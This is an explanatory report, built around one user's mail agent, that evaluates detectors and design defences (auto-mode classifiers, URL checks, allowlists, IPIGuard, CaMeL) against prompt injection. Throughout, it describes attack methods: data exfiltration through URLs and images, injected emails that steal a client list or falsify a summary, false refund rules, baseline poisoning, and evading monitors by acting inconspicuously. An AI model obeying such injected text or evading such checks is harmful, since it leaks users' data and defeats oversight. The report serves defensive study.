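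Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, makes this argument about break-ins on computer networks. He imagines a small installation that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be true. Axelsson admits that his inputs are subjective, but he compares the requirement with published tests, in which every anomaly detector had a false alarm rate at least ten times too high. He also cites research on power station and factory operators suggesting that most people lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false.

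If Joan gives her agent five requests a day, DriftNet would raise a false alarm about every two weeks. She would expect a real hijack only once in five and a half years, and by then she would have dismissed about 150 false alarms. A provider with a million such users would get roughly 76,000 false alarms and 490 true ones every day. The provider could still use the alarms if it could check them automatically, because they narrow five million daily runs down to fewer than 80,000 and include nearly all the hijacks.

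DriftNet's lower false alarm rate for email agents, if accurate, would raise its precision to about 2% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. But that false alarm rate is based on a single false alarm in about 190 harmless runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.01% and 3%. The true rate remains uncertain even when a test produces no false alarms. *AgentShield* (2026) describes a detector that plants fake tools and credentials, which no harmless task should touch, and reports no false alarms in 485 tests of normal use with GPT-4o-mini. The 95% confidence interval still extends to 0.79%, or 79 false alarms in 10,000 runs. To show with the same confidence that a false alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm.

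The kind of harmless mail a person receives also affects how many false alarms a detector raises. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports an experiment with a simple detector that uses tool names and general features of a run. At a base rate of 2%, its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them had alarming content. The same detector might raise few false alarms on mail to Joan's brother but raise them constantly on mail to a bank's fraud department. The same researchers audited eleven published detector evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

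### Normal behaviour changes

An anomaly detector needs a record of normal behaviour, and Joan's agent has none on its first day. A record from other users would help a little, but it can't include her contacts or her firm's habits. These also change after the detector has learned them. If the firm wins a contract to survey a housing estate, Joan may write to twenty new people in a week, open folders she has never used and send large attachments to all of them. Her vendor may add a calendar tool or replace the model, and the agent will then do the same work through different steps.

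A test can easily miss this problem if it keeps normal activity constant. Axelsson describes an evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the American defence research agency. When the detectors faced unfamiliar attacks, their recall fell sharply, but their false alarm rates did not rise. He suspected this was because the evaluators had varied the attacks but not the background traffic.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide* gives a better idea of what happens when normal activity also changes. The researchers rebuilt DriftNet from its description because its code was not available, so their figures are for the rebuilt version, not the original. They set the alarm threshold to catch 80% of hijacks in the training data. On new runs by the kinds of agent it had trained on, the rebuilt detector also caught 80%, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. They then left out each of the five kinds of agent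 in turn, training the detector on the other four and testing it on the one left out. The false alarm rate rose to about 5% for medical and programming agents and 11% for web agents. The share of hijacks it caught fell to 62% for email agents and 35% for banking agents.

Within each unfamiliar kind of agent, the detector still usually gave hijacked runs higher scores than harmless ones. But the scores as a whole had shifted, so the old threshold was in the wrong place. Choosing a new one is hard because a firm that installs a detector doesn't know which of its recent runs were hijacked. The researchers tested two simpler detectors, using 200 unlabelled runs to set a threshold meant to reproduce the old share of alarms. One detector still flagged 22% to 31% of harmless runs. The other caught only 12% to 27% of hijacks when 2% of the runs were hijacked.

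New tools caused false alarms even when the agent's work stayed the same. The researchers hid tool names from a detector that reads the sequence of tools in a run. The share of harmless runs it flagged rose from 4.5% when it recognised every tool to 74% when it recognised none. It had never learned what an unknown tool implies, and in practice it treated one as evidence of an attack. Randomly hiding some tool names during training kept the false alarm rate between 5% and 7%, however many tools were unknown at test time.

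In the hardest test, the researchers trained five detectors on Pinjari and Saint-Germain's synthetic runs and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agents that the causal tests also used. All five did about as well as guessing at ranking hijacked runs above harmless ones, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 (guessing gives 0.5). The rebuilt DriftNet scored 0.48, but it scored 0.96 when the researchers trained it on other AgentDojo tasks. So the design can learn to recognise hijacks in either collection, but what it learned from the synthetic runs didn't help on AgentDojo. Moving to a real inbox could be a smaller or larger change than this, and nobody has published a test that would show which.

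A monitor without such training did much better. In Meta's AlignmentCheck, a language model is prompted with the user's request and the agent's actions, and judges whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.93 with either of two models. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of harmless ones. It needs no record of Joan's habits, so a new project would not make it outdated. But it flagged 31% of the harmless runs in the synthetic collection. Even at the 3.8% rate, if 1 run in 10,000 were hijacked, only about 0.2% of the runs it flagged would be hijacked ones.

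An attack can also become part of the baseline. Axelsson warned in 2000 that an attacker may train an anomaly detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Suppose the dealer's email had hijacked Joan's agent during the month when a detector was learning her habits. The detector's record would then include the theft, with the attacker's address among those her agent had written to, so a second theft would look more normal than the first.

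Updating the baseline more often reduces one of these problems but worsens the other. Weekly updates will keep the baseline current with Joan's new contract, but each one may add a hijack that nobody noticed. Yearly updates give hijacks fewer chances to enter the baseline but cause many more false alarms. Having someone check the runs before they enter the baseline would help with both problems, but that person would have to read a great deal of Joan's mail.

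### Checking before or after an action

A detector that reads the log after a run can't unsend a message the agent has already sent. In tests such as DriftNet's, recall measures the share of hijacks the detector found afterwards, not how much harm it would have prevented.

A late alarm is more useful when the harm can be undone. Joan can delete a forwarding rule, and she can mark a message as unread if she learns of it before she misses the deadline. She cannot undo the theft of her clients' phone numbers, but she can warn the clients so that they don't first learn of it from a fraudster.

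A check before each action could stop the theft at step 8, but it delays the agent. The delay is a fraction of a second with a small neural network such as Trajectory Guard, but about 20 seconds per task with AgentSentry.

More checks also give a detector more opportunities to be wrong. If each check has a false alarm rate f and the checks are independent, a harmless run with k tool calls sets off at least one false alarm with probability

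P(false alarm in the run) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If each check has a 1% false alarm rate, the six calls in Joan's uneventful morning have about a 6% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Checks on the same run are not really independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but a low rate per action can still add up to a troublesome rate per run. AlignmentCheck flags a whole run if it flags any one step. A false alarm during the run is also more disruptive than one from an overnight review, because it delays a reply that Greta Sommer is waiting for, while the overnight one only adds a line to a report.

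A developer can reduce delay and false alarms by checking only the calls that send something out, but an attacker can also do harm through the unchecked calls.

### Harm through normal actions

Stealing a client list is a convenient example because it requires some odd behaviour, but other attacks require much less. Suppose Joan asks her agent to answer new enquiries, and a stranger's email gets it to include Greta's discount in its reply. The agent has opened the fee schedule and answered the person who wrote, exactly as Joan asked, and only the body of the reply contains something the stranger should not know.

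A call that marks a message as read, like the one that hid a contract deadline in the Gray Swan competition, is even less conspicuous. Dziemian and colleagues designed the harmful actions in that competition to relate to what the agent was already doing. For example, an agent fixing a bug might be told to add a security hole to the same program. They left it to future work to vary how closely the harm resembles the task, so their results don't show whether this affects how often attacks succeed. They also doubt that users would find such an action in the agent's tool logs, because the logs are too long and complicated.

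An injection that only makes the agent's summary false may cause no unusual tool call. If the dealer's email made the agent tell Joan that Dilip Rao no longer needs September's receipts, the log would show the same six calls, with the same arguments, as on the clean morning. Joan would miss Friday's deadline because of one sentence in the final answer. To catch that sentence, a detector would have to compare the answer with Dilip's email, which is a test of accuracy more than a search for unusual actions. In two of the competition's 41 scenarios, the organisers judged only the answer, not the tool calls.

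The most direct evidence on this problem comes from *Beyond Instruction Override* by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind AgentSentry. They built 90 cases of what they call task tampering, in which the attacker corrupts the user's own task instead of adding another. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence refers to a false policy that adds $175 for repairs. If the agent applies this policy, it pays $1,074.99. It uses the right tool at the right time and pays the right person, but pays the wrong amount. In 38 of the 90 cases, the harm was in free text, such as the body of an email.

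Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 17% of the time on average across five models, from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23% for DeepSeek V3.1. Two defences, DRIFT and Progent, compare each proposed call with a plan or policy derived from the user's request. With these in place, two of the models proposed 173 corrupted calls in the runs the researchers analysed, and the defences blocked 11. Checks on the calls' arguments blocked all 11, while checks on which tool the agent used, or when, blocked none.

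Anomaly detection differs from plans and policies, and a detector that had learned typical refunds might notice a very large one, but it would have little reason to flag $1,074.99. Catching this case requires knowing that the order record, not the buyer, determines the refund. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues base their definition of prompt injection on this kind of authority. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a false reason would be misinformation rather than prompt injection, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer. The agent's action log could be much the same in both cases.

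### Attackers who know the detector

A detector may also fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack in response. Such an attacker is a realistic assumption for a commercial product. Axelsson pointed out that once a company sells a detector, it can't keep the detector's attack signatures secret from intruders, and the more skilled ones will vary their techniques. A detector that relies on Joan's own contacts has some advantage, because the attacker may not know who they are.

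Defences against prompt injection have a poor record with adaptive attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking 12 well-known defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero. Those 12 used a variety of mechanisms, so the result doesn't prove that detectors of unusual actions will fail in the same way. But it is a good reason not to trust a detector that has been tested only against a fixed set of attacks, as most have been. In the audit of eleven evaluations, only one included adaptive attackers, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain say that DriftNet's robustness to them is unmeasured. *AgentShield* did test against them, with 1,728 runs at three levels of attacker knowledge, and reports no evasion on commercial models. That is encouraging, although the defence's own designers chose the attacks.

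An attacker can reword an email and still aim for the same result, but avoiding a detector of unusual actions may mean giving up some of the actions the attacker wanted. If the detector flags writing to a stranger, opening unrelated files and creating forwarding rules, an attacker who wants to stay hidden must do without them. The detector could then be useful even if it never caught anyone, because it would limit what a careful attacker can take.

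Some evidence for this comes from simulations of robot teams, in which *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (2026) found that an attacker could exceed a calculated limit on damage only by giving up stealth. Nobody appears to have calculated such a limit for a mailbox. Damage there is much harder to define than for a robot, whose error may be measurable in metres, because the harm from a disclosed email depends on its contents.

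The task-tampering results are evidence against the reply, at least in its strong form. In the refund case and others like it, attacks that gave the agent a false rule succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 15% for attacks that directly stated the outcome the attacker wanted. Attackers did not need an obvious command to succeed, and the defences that checked actions rarely stopped them. But Zhang, Bertran and colleagues kept the harmful outcome the same within each case, so their results can't show how much more an attacker could have gained by ignoring the detector and, for instance, emptying the account.

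How much an attacker loses by staying inconspicuous probably depends on the goal. The phishers whom Ho and colleagues studied relied on mass mailings, so a detector that limited them to two or three recipients would have prevented most of their phishing. Someone who wants Joan's whole client list would also struggle to get it out through ordinary replies. But a competitor who wants to know what Greta pays needs only one number, and a fraudster who wants Joan to pay a false invoice needs only one misleading line in her morning summary.

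## What should follow an alarm, and which safeguards need none?

When a detector flags a tool call, the program running the agent can respond in several ways. The response determines how much trouble a false alarm causes and whether a true alarm prevents any harm. The table compares five responses for Joan Pryce's agent.

| Response | What happens to the flagged call | Cost of a false alarm | Suits |
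|---|---|---|---|
| Block | It never runs, and the agent looks for another way | A retry, or an unfinished task | Irreversible actions Joan seldom needs, such as mailing a file to an unknown address |
| Ask Joan | It waits for her answer | An interruption | Irreversible actions she may well want |
| Hold for a time | It runs later unless someone cancels it | A delay | Outgoing mail that is not urgent |
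| Continue with fewer permissions | It doesn't run, and the agent can only read and draft from then on | Joan sends the replies herself | Alarms about something the agent has read |
| Record for review | It runs at once | A line in a report | Reversible actions, such as moving a message to a folder |

A new forwarding rule deserves the same treatment as an outgoing email, because Joan can delete the rule in seconds but cannot recover the mail it has already sent out.

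A hold is useful only if the message is checked before it goes out. If Joan doesn't look at it, the message leaves an hour later and the attack is only delayed. A provider could use that hour better than she could, for example by running a slower test or checking whether agents in other mailboxes have suddenly started writing to the same address. Nobody seems to have published a test of timed holds for agents.

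### Blocking without stopping

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working system that combines several of these responses. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can edit files inside a project without a check, because developers can review and reverse those edits. Riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier before they run. If the classifier blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

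The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. Injected text therefore can't reach it directly, and a hijacked agent's explanations can't sway it. But it also can't trace the source of a tool call's arguments. In Joan's mailbox, it couldn't detect that an address had appeared only in the dealer's email, which is one of the more specific signs of a hijack.

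A quick first stage flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and a slower second stage cleared most of those flagged calls, leaving a false alarm rate of 0.4%. At that rate, a session of 100 calls would have about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, if the calls were independent. A false alarm usually leads to just one retry, which is far less disruptive than ending the run. But the second stage also cleared some dangerous actions, raising the share of 1,000 synthetic data thefts that got through from 1.8% to 5.7%.

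The full system also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. None of this involved email, where consent may be even harder to judge, since an instruction such as "deal with Dilip's request" could cover many actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a prompt injection test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, which also scans tool results for injected instructions. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without these safeguards, so the test can hardly show how much the safeguards added. The results for OpenAI's programming agent, Codex,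 are more informative. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.8% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

Willison (2026) would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem for Claude Code, but wants more independent confirmation. On 22 October 2026, the company announced that it would extend the approach by making auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans the following week. The published figures are all for programming.

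### How carefully do people read approval requests?

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. Careful users would do the same if that many requests were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks and did not know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

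Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so asking them as well would have added very little.

The 13.6% refusal rate calls for some caution, because Anthropic sells the alternative to manual approval and the testers had nothing of their own at stake. An email address is also easier to read than a shell command, so Joan might well notice that her agent wants to send the client list to somebody she has never heard of. No comparable experiment with email appears to exist. Still, the rate is so low that a developer should not count on the user to stop an attack.

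Asking users to approve fewer, larger decisions may help. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users probably reject plans because they would produce bad code rather than because they are dangerous, but they are evidently reading them. A mail agent could show Joan all of the morning's outgoing messages at once, with recipients and attachments, instead of asking about each one separately.

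### OpenAI's Safe Url

OpenAI tries to ask the user only when a web request might send out private data. Its Safe Url check looks for requests that would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. When it finds one, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. The check applies to pages the agent opens in the Atlas browser or Deep Research, to Atlas bookmarks, and to Deep Research searches.

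OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on web addresses that doesn't require a model to recognise private data. A separate crawler records public web addresses, much as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. Before the agent loads an address automatically, the program looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. An address in the index existed independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. The program treats any other address as unverified.

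A list of trusted sites would be weaker than a public index of full addresses, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. EchoLeak and the Superhuman attack both got past lists of trusted sites. But the full addresses they used would not have been in a public index, because those addresses contained the victims' data.

The drawback is that the check also warns about any harmless address that the crawler hasn't seen. This could be a particular nuisance in email, where booking confirmations, parcel tracking and shared documents often use links made for a single recipient. OpenAI's post doesn't report how many leaks the check stops or how often it warns about harmless links.

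OpenAI has also published a paper on the method, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. A security researcher who had reported the flaw to OpenAI in early 2023 discusses the paper in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI added a first version of the check in December 2023 and strengthened it around August 2025. In between, the researcher found ways around it and found OpenAI apps that lacked it. He considers the current version a significant improvement, but both he and OpenAI acknowledge that small amounts of information can still leak. That matters if the secret is a single number, such as Greta Sommer's discount.

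### Restrictions in ordinary software

Some safeguards work without judging whether an attack is under way. The simplest is a recipient allowlist. Before each email goes out, ordinary code checks the recipient against a list of approved addresses and blocks the email if the address isn't there. No wording in an email can change the result, as long as the agent can't edit the list. However, Joan's agent could no longer answer a new client, and a small firm depends on new clients. Allowing replies to anyone who has written would solve that problem but also put the attacker on the list.

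A developer can also separate the permission to read from the permission to send. Willison quotes a paper on secure design patterns, which says that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way of triggering a consequential action. For Joan, this could mean that the agent can only write drafts in any run in which it opens mail. It could still send a message she dictates, in a run that reads nothing from outside, but it could not answer routine enquiries while she is out on a survey.

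Neither measure affects what the chat window or other software loads automatically. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that automatically received previews of web links, including page titles and short extracts. Instructions hidden in a preview made the agent send out private data in about 89% of 480 runs, even though its answer to the user could look harmless. The agent used a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, so the rate is weak evidence about stronger models.

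Developers can stop data from leaving this way by switching off automatic loading. Microsoft did so for images in Bing Chat in May 2023. Willison (2024) describes a similar setting in Slack, where apps can post messages without link previews. The user loses pictures and previews in the assistant's answers, which matters little in a mail summary.

Another option is to give the agent less text. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a method in which a language model decides in advance which data the agent needs from a tool and in what format, such as a date or an email address. A parser then passes on only those items. If the agent needs Maria's address, it doesn't receive the rest of her contact entry, which could contain a malicious instruction.

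A summary is harder, because the agent needs the whole email. Here, Yu and colleagues first check whether the text makes a model call a tool. If it does, they reject the text or have the model remove the passage that caused the call. With both steps, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded on the AgentDojo benchmark. But the second step does depend on recognising an attack, and it might delete Dilip Rao's reasonable request for receipts.

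### IPIGuard: fix the plan before reading the mail

A more ambitious approach has the agent decide what to do before it reads anything from outside. In *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model turns the user's request into a graph of tool calls, with arrows showing which calls need the results of others. The model marks any argument it doesn't know yet, such as an address it still has to look up, and fills it in during the run.

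The agent may add calls to the plan later, but only to tools that read information. If Greta's question makes the fee schedule relevant, the agent can open it. If the dealer's email asks for the client list, the agent may open that too, but it can't add a call to send it anywhere.

An injected instruction can still cause harm if it uses a tool that is already in the plan. Suppose Joan has asked the agent to send one email, and the agent reads an injected instruction to send another. The agent might put the attacker's address into the planned call. To prevent this, IPIGuard lets the model respond to the injected instruction with a pretend call, returns a fake confirmation, and then has the model fill in the arguments for the planned call.

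In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, IPIGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 13.2% to 0.7%. The agent completed 67% of harmless tasks with the defence and 68% without it, but the defence more than doubled the input tokens used and increased the time per task from about 7 seconds to 14. As with the causal tests on this benchmark, a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

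IPIGuard's distinction between reading and acting is also too simple for Joan's agent, which can leak data through fetch URL. An and colleagues treat read-only calls as safe, and say that visiting a website the attacker chose has no real impact. For Joan's agent, IPIGuard would have to treat fetch URL as a way of sending data.

The design rules out requests such as "Do what Maria asks in her email", because the agent must make its plan before it reads the email. An and colleagues consider such requests unsafe, and MELON takes a similar position.

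### CaMeL: track where each piece of data came from

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, also fixes the plan in advance and then follows the data through it. It builds on a design that Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, says he proposed in 2023, with one model that plans and another that reads. Suppose Joan asks her agent to send September's receipts to Maria, whose address is in Dilip's email. CaMeL would proceed as follows:

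1. A privileged model sees Joan's request but none of her mail. It writes a short program that finds Dilip's email, extracts the address, opens the receipts and sends them.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns only an address.
3. The software that runs the program attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from Dilip's email keeps that origin.
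4. Before the send-mail call, a policy checks the tags. If the address is on Joan's list of trusted recipients, the message goes out. Otherwise, the program asks her.

Willison's original design had no tags, so a false address in Dilip's email would have gone into the call unchecked. CaMeL's policy would catch the address because it came from the email, whether or not the email contained an instruction. None of the causal tests in the earlier section can do this reliably.

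The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on newer models in systems where a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents, such as those for email, calendar and files. Using CaMeL in each agent cut the attack success rate, averaged over five models, from 12.9% to 0.2%.

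The remaining attacks succeeded where one agent passed work to another. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never acted on the instruction, but included it in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues then made agents pass instructions and data separately, and none of the 949 attempted attacks on each model succeeded.

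These tests ran without any policies about recipients or readers, so they measured only the benefit of a fixed plan. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, which suggests that the benchmark's attacks are too weak to test some current models.

In a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, though by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. This is partly because the privileged model has to write code for data it hasn't seen. It needs the exact format of every tool's results in advance, and it can't revise the program if an email contains something unexpected. The program can include alternatives, such as one reply if Greta accepts the quote and another if she declines, but the model has to anticipate them.

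Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, a limitation the CaMeL paper acknowledges. If the policies are too strict, Joan gets constant approval requests and may start accepting them by habit. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through.

Each policy is also limited to checking one tool call at a time. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, point out that such a policy can't naturally express a requirement about the whole run, such as drafting a reply to every client who wrote today. Their extension checks the program against such rules before any tool runs, and has the model repair a plan that fails. It also blocks some safe plans, because it must account for every way a loop might run.

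### Three safeguards for Joan's agent

Suppose Joan's firm considers three of the simpler measures. The first is an allowlist of her four contacts. The second, drafts only, prevents the agent from sending mail or fetching web pages in any run that reads her inbox. The third, no automatic loading, prevents her mail program from loading images or links in the agent's answers until she clicks on them.

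| Leak | Allowlist | Drafts only | No automatic loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client list emailed to an unknown address | Stops it | Stops it unless Joan sends the draft | Leaves it open |
| Client list emailed to Dilip's account, which an attacker has taken over | Leaves it open | Stops it unless Joan sends the draft | Leaves it open |
| Greta's discount included in a reply to Tom Hale, who forwards it | Leaves it open | Stops it unless Joan sends the draft | Leaves it open |
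| Private data in the address of a web page the agent fetches | Leaves it open | Stops it | Leaves it open |
| Private data in the address of an image in the agent's answer | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Stops it |

The allowlist stops only one of the five, although that one is the theft described in the earlier sections. It doesn't protect against an attacker who has taken over an allowed recipient's account. It also treats the fee schedule, which Dilip may have good reason to see, the same as the client list.

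Limiting the agent to drafts and blocking automatic loading together cover every row, as long as Joan doesn't send a bad draft or click a bad link. These safeguards wouldn't have inconvenienced her on the uneventful morning, but on other days she would have to send each reply herself and look up web pages separately. Even with both in place, an email could still make the summary false and cause her to miss Dilip's deadline.

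It also makes her the last check on everything that leaves the firm. The programming experiment suggests she may do this poorly, though she should fairly easily spot a draft to an unfamiliar address with the client list attached. A draft to Tom that mentions Greta's discount would be much harder to spot, because he is a colleague and the message might be innocent.
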